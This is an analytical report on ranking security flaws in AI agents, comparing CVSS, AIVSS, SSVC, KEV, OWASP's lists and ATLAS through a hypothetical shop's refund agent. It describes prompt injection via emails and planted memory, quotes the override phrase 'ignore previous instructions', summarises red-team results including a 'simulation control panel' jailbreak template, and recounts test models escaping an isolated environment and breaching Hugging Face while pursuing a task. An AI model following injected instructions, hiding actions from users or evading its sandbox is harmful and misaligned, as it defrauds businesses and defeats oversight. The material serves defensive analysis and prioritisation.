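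Finding A has the highest score under both CVSS and AIVSS, but the decision tree ranks it below B, C and D because nobody has reported an attack and the assistant has little power. The tree does not use A's worst-case CVSS score. If attackers started exploiting A, it would move to out-of-cycle.

The same change matters even more for C. If fraudsters started sending hidden instructions to the refund agent, C would become immediate, but its AIVSS score would barely change.

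B, C and D tie, so the team still has to choose between them. It could sensibly install the vendor's fix for B first, since it is ready, while developers start on C and D.

### Where the draft tree is weak

The refund agent's level is less certain than it appears in the table. CERT/CC recommends deriving the level from three further judgements in its *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*: how much the agent can do, how far it adapts to its surroundings, and how predictable and traceable it is. The refund agent is in the top category for how much it can do, because it acts with little supervision. If the team also judges its behaviour to be opaque, its level is prime mover, regardless of how far it adapts.

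An agent whose tool calls nobody logs can reasonably be called opaque. If the refund agent were classed as a prime mover, C and D would stay at out-of-cycle and E would join them. Adding the logs could then bring the agent back down to specialist. This route gives the missing logs more weight than a direct judgement does, but a team would have to work through all the supporting tables to see that.

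The draft also does little to separate findings in the same agent. CERT/CC intends the agentic impact level to apply to the whole system and defines systemic impact by what the agent can affect, so only exploitation varies from one flaw to the next. If the refund agent had twenty flaws with public exploits, all twenty would be out-of-cycle, including those that did little damage. CISA's table avoids some of this by distinguishing partial from total control. A team could do the same, or judge systemic impact separately for each finding.

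Most combinations in the draft also require fast action. Of the 27, eight lead to "immediate", eleven to "out-of-cycle", seven to "scheduled" and one to "defer". Most findings won't necessarily be urgent, because some combinations will be much more common than others. But an organisation with many powerful agents could find most of its backlog in the first two groups.

### Which agent flaws get a CVE

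KEV already includes flaws in products that people use to build and run agents. Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, has appeared at least twice:

- CISA added CVE-2026-55255 on 7 July 2026, according to SIRP's *CVE-2026-55255*. The deadline was 10 July, as Qualys' *CISA Warns About Langflow Authorization Bypass Vulnerability Exploitation (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports.
- CVE-2026-9198 followed in early August, with a CVSS score of 9.8, according to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*. Attackers could run code without logging in by chaining several API functions, as ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains.

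In early September, CISA's additions to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities included flaws in the workflow tool Kestra, the web framework Starlette and LiteLLM, which passes requests to different AI models, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The catalogue also includes a flaw in n8n, another workflow tool, whose developers released a patch in December 2025. SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* reports that agencies had two weeks to install it.

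CVE-2026-55255 is a clear example of an agent flaw that qualifies for a CVE. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55255*, any logged-in user could run another user's flow (a sequence of steps built in Langflow) by putting the flow's ID in a request. The fault is in one product that many organisations install, and version 1.9.2 fixes it.

The scores for this flaw also show why Anthropic's advice puts KEV before EPSS. The vendor rated the flaw's severity at 9.9, according to Qualys, while SIRP lists it as 8.4. SIRP also gives an EPSS probability of 23%, although CISA had already confirmed attacks. A team that ignored KEV and set its EPSS threshold at 30% would have left the flaw open.

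If the shop had built its refund agent with Langflow, the flaw in Langflow would still have a CVE, a forecast and a deadline. Finding C would have none of these, because the combination of public mailbox, payment tool and missing approval step exists only at this shop. The organisations authorised to assign CVEs cover flaws in products. A vendor that sold the same refund agent to thousands of shops might assign a CVE to the agent's weakness to hidden instructions, but no outside body has much reason to catalogue one shop's configuration.

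Even with a CVE, C might not qualify for KEV. CISA defines active exploitation as running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, but the fraudster's email contains only an instruction in English. CISA could interpret "code" broadly enough to include the instruction. To be listed, the flaw would also need a clear remedy, which prompt injection may never have.

In May 2026, CISA (2026) introduced a web form that makes it easier to nominate exploited flaws for its KEV catalogue, but the same flaws qualify and each nomination still needs a CVE. The agency acknowledged in an earlier post, *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, that this requirement can slow the response to a new flaw that has no identifier yet. VulnCheck says its own catalogue often has evidence of exploitation days, months or even years before KEV does. Earlier evidence would help with findings A and B, but neither catalogue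 would include an attack on this shop's refund agent.

A team can still run C and D through a decision tree, because SSVC doesn't require a CVE. Spring and colleagues define a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. The question about exploitation is harder to answer for C and D. Thousands of other organisations might notice and report an attack that uses A or B, but evidence for C and D has to come from the shop's own records, and finding E is that nothing logs the agent's tool calls. Until that changes, the shop could be under attack while its analysts keep recording C and D as "public proof of concept". A team that ranks by evidence of exploitation should therefore add the logs early, even though the tree allows E to wait for regular maintenance.

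## Limit the agent first: the case against ranking flaws one by one

The shop would learn from its logs that a fraudster had manipulated its refund agent, but only after the agent had paid. Some security specialists would therefore take away some of the agent's powers before ranking any findings. They expect a language model to follow a hidden instruction sooner or later, so they want to limit what the agent can do when that happens. One limit can reduce the damage from several flaws, including flaws nobody has reported yet.

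### Why prompt injection resists patching

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this case in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that developers who treat the two attacks as alike will choose the wrong defences.

A parameterised query stops SQL injection whatever the input. If a customer types an SQL command into the surname box, the database searches for that text as a surname instead of running it. A developer can therefore apply the defence, test it and close the finding.

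Language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train the model to favour their instructions, mark the email as data, or scan it for signs of an attack. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but points out that they impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't make. A fraudster can get past a filter that blocks "ignore previous instructions" by rephrasing the request, and the possible wordings are endless.

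A "confused deputy" is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and tells designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the organisation can't tolerate that risk, the job may not suit a language model.

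This argument explains why nobody can promise a success rate of zero, but not how low the rate can go. David C says only that there is "a good chance" developers will never fully solve the problem. OpenAI gave a similar warning that month about its browser agent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

### How often injection succeeds

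*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. In each scenario, the agent had a harmless job and the attacker wrote part of something it would read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final reply. In one scenario, a fake marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

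Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. One template, in which the attacker tells the model that it is inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models is not enough and that developers also need to constrain what agents can do. The contestants had advantages that a fraudster would lack, since they could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for.

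Those models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, builds a benchmark from attacks that worked in its contests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives results for 1,804 of these attacks. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% with 15 attempts on a nearly identical set, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

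A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore ran further tests on Fable 5.1, with and without extra safeguards. In all three settings, the safeguards include probes that check what the agent reads for injected instructions. For browsing, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
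|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 of 40, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 of 14, 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 of 110, 0 of 110 |

The coding figures come from an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same 40 scenarios, which is much more help than a real attacker would get. The browsing test was easier in one respect, because testers developed its attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new safeguards. The 0% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

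Computer use, in which the agent works through a screen, mouse and keyboard, has improved quickly. In a similar test in February 2026, attackers who had up to 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 broke through 78.6% of the time, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The figure for Fable 5.1 was two scenarios out of 14, or about 14%.

Every successful attack in the coding test went through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic's system uses when a request looks like risky cybersecurity work. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A customer who chose the agent because Fable 5.1 is robust would therefore still have been exposed through Opus 4.8.

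More training may not steadily close the remaining gap. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. The competition had this problem too, since one person submitted all 63 successful versions of the simulation attack. *FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, also reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, during realistic office tasks.

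The shop would still need limits with a better model. If the model failed on 0.1% of malicious emails instead of 15%, the average cost of each email would fall from £60 to 40p, and the £2,000 monthly tolerance would cover 5,000 of them. For one-off wrong refunds, changing the model could therefore do more than the £50 cap. But an attacker who needs only one success to plant a false memory or obtain a customer's record would still have a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 independent attempts.

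### Three rules for limiting an agent

**Least privilege** means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle for computer systems in 1975. For agents, David C recommends a stricter version that came from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this version, a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

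A customer may see their own orders and ask for a refund. Under this rule, the refund agent could do the same while reading that customer's email, provided the shop had verified the sender. It could not open another customer's order or pay anyone. The agent could only propose refunds, which is less than the shop wanted.

**Approval for consequential actions** means a person confirms a payment, deletion or similar step before it happens. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that tells them when to stop and ask. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These tests measured the models' own mistakes, so they don't show how well the policy would resist an attacker.

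The policy is also an instruction to the model, which might follow an injected instruction instead. David C prefers deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule every time. The shop could program its payment system to block any refund that an employee hasn't approved, whatever the model outputs.

**Separation** means not combining untrusted input, private data and outward communication in one agent. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. To steal data, an attacker needs a way to give the agent instructions, private data it can reach, and a channel to send that data out. The refund agent provides all three because it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and writes replies.

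To separate them, the shop could have one model read the email and fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. That model would have no other tools. Ordinary code would check that the order belonged to the sender, and a second model would write the reply from the form and the order without seeing the email. A fraudster could still lie about a broken kettle, but text hidden in the email could not make the second model disclose another customer's order.

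This kind of separation does not prevent every harm. An agent can issue a wrong refund with only untrusted input and a payment tool, without any private data. Anthropic warns more broadly that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for a user.

There is little evidence on how much these designs reduce an agent's usefulness. One of them, CaMeL, builds the agent's plan from the user's request alone, so that text the agent reads later can't change it. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents that pass work to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports that no attack succeeded on one benchmark, while on another, the agents' average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent had its own separate safeguards. That comparison leaves out agents with no safeguards, so the full loss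 of usefulness could be larger.

### New scores for C and D

Suppose the shop requires an employee to approve every refund, restricts the agent's tools to the current customer's orders, and deletes the agent's notes after each conversation. Four of the ten AIVSS factors then fall by half a point each.

| Factor | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 0.5 | The agent still sends replies without approval, but not refunds |
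| Tools | 1 | 0.5 | The tools can reach only one customer's orders |
| Persistence | 1 | 0.5 | Notes last for one conversation |
| Self-modification | 0.5 | 0 | Old notes no longer shape later conversations |
| **Total of all ten factors** | **8.0** | **6.0** | |

With the new total in the AIVSS formula, and a demonstrated exploit as before, the scores are:

- C: 6.9 + (3.1 × 0.6 × 0.97) = 8.7, down from 9.3
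- D: 5.8 + (4.2 × 0.6 × 0.97) = 8.2, down from 9.1.

Both findings move from Critical to High without a patch. Finding E also falls, from High (7.2) to Medium (6.7). Findings A and B keep their scores because they affect the other agent.

C's change of band depends on more than one limit. If an analyst left self-modification at 0.5, the total would be 6.5 and C would score 8.9, still High. With only two of the four reductions, C would score 9.0 and stay Critical.

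The new score for D overstates the remaining risk. Once the agent deletes its notes, a false entry can affect only the conversation in which the attacker planted it. This ends the repeated wrong refunds and the refusals to genuine customers, which were the reasons D ranked so high. The formula can't reflect this improvement because it keeps the original base score of 5.8 as a minimum. Analysts should redo the CVSS assessment after a change this large.

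AIVSS also gives only weak support for limiting the agent because of C. OWASP recommends limiting the agent rather than patching the flaw when the agent adds far more to the score than the flaw does, but the agent contributed only 2.4 of C's original 9.3 points. The better reason to limit the agent is that C has no complete patch.

### Patches, costs and inattentive approvers

Critics can point out that attackers are exploiting flaws in agent software that have complete patches, such as CVE-2026-55255 in Langflow. Limits on the refund agent would do nothing about finding B, which attackers are exploiting in the document assistant. Limits also depend on software that may have its own flaws, as OpenClaw's sandbox did. A team that postpones updates to redesign an agent could leave open a flaw that attackers are already using. The case for limits is much stronger for findings like C, which have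 no update to install.

Limits also make the agent less useful. If the shop handles 3,000 refunds a month and an employee spends two minutes approving each, approval takes 100 hours a month. At £15 an hour, that costs £1,500, not far below the £2,000 of fraud the shop was willing to tolerate. Customers would wait longer for their money and have to repeat themselves once the agent stopped keeping notes. If only a fifth of refunds exceed £50, requiring approval for those alone would cost £300. The agent would still pay smaller refunds by itself, so an analyst might leave autonomy at 1, which would put C at 8.9.

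Approval fails if employees click "yes" without reading, and someone who sees hundreds of genuine requests has little reason to read the next one closely. Even careful reading may not help much if the manipulated agent writes the request. Dziemian and colleagues note that a compromised model may invent a plausible explanation for a harmful action, and that records of an agent's tool calls are often too long and complex for people to check. The approval screen should therefore show the order value and the customer's original email, taken directly from the shop's systems.

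If the approver stops half of the fraudulent refunds, the average loss from a malicious email falls from £60 to £30. A £50 limit on the agent, enforced by the payment system, would cut the loss to £7.50, even if nobody was watching. Where the shop can set a fixed limit, it should rely on that first and save approval for cases that need judgement.

### Which agent to limit first

An organisation with dozens of agents can't redesign them all at once, so it still has to set priorities. It can rank the agents, which are fewer than the findings, by David C's worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to an agent's tools. An attacker with the refund agent's tools could take money, read customers' orders and send email in the shop's name, while one with the document assistant's tools could read product manuals and staff policies. The refund agent comes first, although the organisation still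 has to decide how much each loss would matter.

For the five findings, this approach puts C and D first, since the same limits reduce both. E comes next. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures can reveal them. B and A would normally follow as ordinary updates, but the team should install the fix for B immediately, because attackers are already using the flaw and redesigning the refund agent could take weeks.

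## Do the taxonomies cover what happens to agents?

Every method so far has ranked finding C, the hidden instructions in email, first among the refund agent's problems, either alone or tied with D. OWASP's contributors would probably agree, since they have ranked prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models three times in a row. But prompt injection appears so rarely in public incident records that a ranking based on those records alone would leave it out of the top ten.

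A team that takes its priorities from a catalogue relies on the compilers' view of what goes wrong. The compilers could have ranked the risks wrongly or missed some.

### How OWASP ordered its 2026 list

OWASP (2026) published the latest version of its Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), this list covers models that serve as one component of an application, while the Agentic Top 10 covers models that act, using tools and memory. OWASP says that neither list is complete on its own.

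Earlier versions relied on practitioners' judgement. This time the project's leaders also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built classifiers to process the records, and 6,639 contained enough detail to sort. Two security companies, Invicti and ReversingLabs, report that the practitioners' vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. ReversingLabs interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson. OWASP's announcement (2026) confirms the approach but not the numbers. It quotes Wilson as saying that the project tested expertise against "thousands of real-world incidents".

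The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they want the list to reflect a consensus and worried that one noisy year of data could override it. They thought a quarter of the weight was enough for the data to move a risk up or down when it differed widely from the vote.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
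| 3 | Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs) | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing and money) | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling, in which an application uses a model's output without checking it, fell five places even though OWASP widened the category. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

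### Where the vote and the record disagree

In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP argues that few successful prompt injection attacks reach a public database because teams "fight injection hard".

That may be right, but the count could have other explanations. Vulnerability databases would probably miss an attack on a weakness that exists at only one shop, like finding C. Classifiers may also have sorted some attacks by their result. For example, an injected instruction that makes an agent send out a customer's record could count as sensitive information disclosure. Or attackers may prefer easier methods.

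OWASP's explanation is also in tension with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be true if the defences around the model provide most of the protection. But a high incident count would have supported first place, and OWASP considers a low count consistent with it too, so the incident data can't test the ranking without some measure of how many attacks the defences stopped.

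OWASP probably combined something more detailed than ranks, such as the share of votes each risk received. Prompt injection came first in the vote and no higher than eleventh in the incident record, so a weighted average of its ranks would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Under that method, any risk that came third on both measures would have ranked above it. A team that wanted to give incidents half the weight would need the underlying numbers, because it could not work out the new order from the published ranks.

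The widest disagreement is over misinformation, and it runs in the opposite direction. According to Invicti, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it came near the top in the incident record. OWASP's explanation is that a model's wrong answer can now set off a wrong action. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. The choice of databases may exaggerate the gap, because a collection of AI harms is likely to include many confidently wrong answers, which outsiders notice more easily than a hidden instruction.

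Even so, the result shows an omission in the shop's own list. The refund agent could misread an order and refund £300 for a £30 kettle without any attacker involved. None of the five findings covers this, because the security team was testing for manipulation.

The evidence is strongest where the vote matches the record. Infosecurity Magazine reports a close match for sensitive information disclosure. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says the agreement is clearest on excessive agency. This gives some support to limiting agents, although Zenity has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agent security.

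OWASP's leaders go further and say they now have evidence for their main recommendation, which is to assume the model will be fooled and build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. Incident counts support the first half of that advice better than the second, because they only show how often something went wrong. Showing that limits help would require comparing similar agents with and without them.

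Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the advice. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an agent also restricts its ability to find and fix its own security gaps. He said teams should invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. He offers no data either. His approach works better for mistakes a team can reverse, such as a false bug report, than for refunds to fraudsters, who are unlikely to return the money.

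### Less evidence for the agent lists

The incident data applies to the LLM list rather than the Agentic Top 10, the list written for agents. The launch post for the Agentic Top 10 named incidents for only six of the ten risks.

AIVSS is no better supported on this point. Its contributors placed goal manipulation among the three most severe categories in a December 2025 survey, but that survey recorded opinions. The result is consistent with the LLM vote, since prompt injection is a common way to manipulate an agent's goal. But both groups of experts come from OWASP's community, so they may share blind spots. The misinformation result shows that practitioners can agree on a low rank for something that ranks near the top in incident records.

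### Testing the claim that ATLAS has gaps

Critics say ATLAS leaves out important parts of attacks on agents. Some of these claims are easy to check in the catalogue's data file.

MITRE created ATLAS's Command and Control tactic (communicating with compromised systems to direct them) on 11 April 2024 and its Lateral Movement tactic on 27 October 2025. A March 2026 draft from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrongly said that ATLAS lacked both.

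A weaker version of the criticism could still hold, because a tactic is a heading whose value depends on the techniques under it. MITRE's description of Lateral Movement mostly concerns attackers moving towards infrastructure for building AI, such as model registries and training pipelines. A team whose agents pass work to one another would need to check whether the techniques cover attacks that move between agents.

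The mistake also shows why anyone claiming a gap should name the version they checked. ATLAS now changes monthly, so a fair criticism can be out of date within weeks. OWASP dealt with a similar problem in its 2026 LLM list by putting all its links to other frameworks in one appendix. The appendix names the version of each of the nine frameworks it covers, including ATLAS, the AI RMF and AIVSS.

Cisco made a broader complaint when it released its own AI security framework in December 2025. It argued that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the problem, which ranges from harmful content to collusion between agents. The complaint is fair, though Cisco sells AI security products. OWASP has conceded the point about its own two lists, and ATLAS has no equivalent of the cascading failures in the Agentic Top 10. But wider coverage wouldn't by itself produce a better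 order of fixes, because the shop already has more than a hundred techniques to filter and a longer catalogue would add to them.

The best measure of a gap in a catalogue would be the share of well-described incidents that fit none of its categories. OWASP's project has the largest set of records here, but neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti reports that share. The project couldn't classify 1,075 records, 14% of the total, but these don't count towards the share because they lacked enough detail.

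MITRE mapped all four attacks in its OpenClaw investigation to ATLAS, but four cases are too few to estimate what share of attacks on agents ATLAS covers. MITRE also identified new techniques during the investigation. If a taxonomy's compilers add an entry for whatever doesn't fit, the latest version will cover every case they have studied. A fair test would use a version of ATLAS from before the incidents and count what it didn't cover.

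### Harm with no human attacker

ATLAS is designed around an adversary, which leaves a gap. MITRE's description of each of the 16 tactics begins with "The adversary is", but an incident in July 2026 had no adversary in the usual sense.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a security incident that month. On 21 July OpenAI said that its pre-release models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show what the models could do. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

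OpenAI describes these actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. An internal research model carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report. The report discusses the incident alongside reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

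An adversary taxonomy is useful for describing what happened to Hugging Face. Whether the intruder was a person or a model, a defender there had to remove it and would want to know how it got in and what it reached. ATLAS and ATT&CK have names for many of the steps an intruder takes, and the defences against a step don't usually depend on who takes it.

From OpenAI's side, the taxonomy fits much less well. Tactics describe what an attacker wants, but the agents were trying to complete a task that OpenAI had set them. They also started inside OpenAI's environment, so there was no outsider to keep out at the beginning. The maturity field's Realized value also requires an attacker, so a technique that only an unprompted agent had used might not qualify, however much damage it did.

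The OWASP Agentic Top 10 has a category for this, ASI10 (rogue agents). It helps a team name the problem and add it to their list, but one category can't show which step to block.

Neither catalogue covers the decision to run the tests with some safeguards off. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. Agents had already communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in an internal system in early July. Treating those events as warnings about the next test is a job for governance and monitoring.

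### What the October 2026 guidance adds

The US government has since proposed terms for incidents like this one. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A prompt injection counts as an instruction, so it can't be the primary cause of a control incident.

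The agencies call an event a control incident when the AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident when a system or its information is the target. The July breach was both, but the refund agent could have either kind without the other. If it paid £900 because of hidden text in an email, that would not be primarily a control incident. If it worked around its payment limit unprompted, to close a complaint faster, that would be a control incident even if no system had been hacked. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples.

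The guidance consists of ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of the preparation is familiar, such as least privilege and a list of the network addresses an agent may reach. Other parts respond more directly to agents that act on their own:

- limit communication between agents to the channels intended for it
- give agents clear instructions about the scope of the task and its restrictions
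- write down how to respond to defined scenarios, and automate the enforcement
- set up a way for outsiders to report that an agent has affected them.

The agencies also introduce the term "near-miss" for an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Recording near-misses lets a team act before an agent does serious harm.

The agencies tell organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". When a team ranks ordinary flaws, it should therefore ask whether the agent could exploit them, as well as the usual question of whether an outsider can reach them. This matters more for an agent that works for hours on difficult technical tasks than for one that answers questions about staff policies.

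If the shop ranked its five findings only by the harm its agents could do without an attacker, the order would be almost the reverse of the attack map's.

| Order | Finding | How it matters when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E: nothing logs the refund agent's tool calls | The owner can't tell the agent's own mistakes from fraud, or spot a near-miss |
| 2 | D: an attacker can plant false entries in the refund agent's memory | The same unchecked memory could store a false rule that the agent wrote by mistake |
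| 3 | A: attackers can run code through a library in the document assistant | The assistant could use the flaw itself, though this is unlikely in its present job |
| 4 | B: attackers can read files through the document assistant's connector | The assistant could read files outside its task, but the files are not sensitive |
| 5 | C: the refund agent follows instructions hidden in email | Somebody has to write the instructions |

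The shop shouldn't adopt this order, because fraudsters are a more likely source of loss than an agent that sets out to evade its limits. The table is more useful for comparing fixes. A better filter for hidden instructions wouldn't prevent a refund the agent got wrong by itself, while the £50 cap limits both kinds of loss. The cap should therefore count for more than it does as a fix for C alone.

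The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, and say only that it "may also apply" to those that deploy them. They ask organisations to set severity scores for control incidents but leave a shared scale to future work, so a team with ten incidents would still have to decide for itself which to investigate first.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

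Researchers could test OWASP's explanation for the missing prompt injection incidents. If good defence keeps the count low, organisations with weak defences should suffer many more successful injections than similar organisations with strong ones. If the classifiers sorted attacks by their results, researchers who reread the disclosure incidents should find injected instructions behind many of them. If neither prediction held, attackers may not be using prompt injection much, and its first place in the list would be harder to defend.

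To judge the order of the agent lists, researchers would need incidents that involved agents, including cases from organisations' private records. They should record each incident's cause and consequence separately. They should also record the loss, because a hundred false bug reports may do less damage than one stolen customer database. At least two people should sort each case independently, using a fixed version of the catalogue and an option for "none of these". The share of cases marked "none of these" would measure the catalogue's gaps, and disagreements between the sorters would show how clear its categories are.

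The October guidance could produce some of this evidence, because its last three practices cover telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. But reporting is voluntary, and a collection limited to control incidents would leave out attacks caused mainly by prompt injection. A fraud carried out through finding C could therefore be missing from both that collection and the public databases, unless somebody also collected reports from the businesses that run agents.

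## Do scores agree, predict attacks and arrive in time?

Public records include few prompt injection attacks, so it is hard to judge how highly to rank the risk. Flaws with CVEs are much better documented, and researchers have used those records to test the scoring methods themselves. A score is a good basis for ordering fixes only if different assessors roughly agree on it, it identifies the flaws attackers go on to use, and it is available before the attacks begin.

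### People who score the same flaw

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each with version 3.1. The flaws included common types such as SQL injection. Participants disagreed about Scope, the metric for whether a flaw can harm anything beyond the component that contains it. For each of the five flaws whose Scope ratings the researchers analysed, about 60% of participants said the harm was limited to that component and 40% said it could extend further. The majority was wrong about two of the five, according to CVSS's official examples.

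When 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68% of them changed a severity rating. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people gave the officially correct answer. Consulting the documentation helped, but 30% of participants had never read it.

CVSS 4.0 replaced Scope with questions about subsequent systems, so analysts still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends. OWASP's instruction to count every system the agent can reach should reduce disagreement about that boundary in AIVSS.

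Organisations also publish different scores for the same vulnerability. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the NVD's scores with those from the vendors, researchers and others who issue CVEs. Of the 43,997 CVEs in its statistical analysis, 26,931 (61%) had two different scores. Relative to the NVD's scores, vendors' scores were about 1.2 points higher than other issuers', other things being equal. A gap of that size would move finding A from Critical to High.

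Some of these differences are legitimate. A company that distributes an open-source program with extra protections switched on can reasonably score a flaw in it lower than the program's original developers would. Other differences are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft CVEs in which every entry had the same description, type of weakness and affected product. Microsoft gave different metric values within 75 of those groups, and the NVD did so within 62. The researchers also report that agreement has improved since 2025.

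The nearest equivalent for AIVSS is the exercise by Aviv and colleagues, in which eight raters scored threats to a payments protocol. They used the averaging formula that version 0.8 has since replaced, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of the current version.

A test that compared only final AIVSS scores would hide some disagreement between analysts, because the formula compresses differences between findings in a capable agent. Suppose one analyst gives finding C a CVSS score of 6.9 and another gives it 5.7. With the same factor total, their AIVSS scores are 9.3 and 9.0. Both scores are Critical, so the analysts would seem to agree even though they had assessed the flaw quite differently.

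A better test would need several dozen analysts from different organisations to score the same findings, working from the same written description of each agent. It would compare their answers on each metric and factor, and how they ranked the findings. Some of the findings should have no CVE, because organisations have to score those themselves.

### Methods that rank the same flaws

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four methods to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The methods were Microsoft's CVSS scores, EPSS, CISA's earlier SSVC tree, and the Exploitability Index, an academic model that predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and the product's history. (Microsoft has a separate rating with the same name.) Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four methods.

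The researchers' statistic for agreement beyond chance was close to zero for every pair of methods, but it overstates the disagreement because they sorted scores into bands of equal width. Most EPSS probabilities are very low and most CVSS scores are in the upper half of their scale, so two methods could rank flaws in the same order and still place them in different bands. When the researchers compared rankings directly, they found weak to moderate agreement between CVSS and EPSS.

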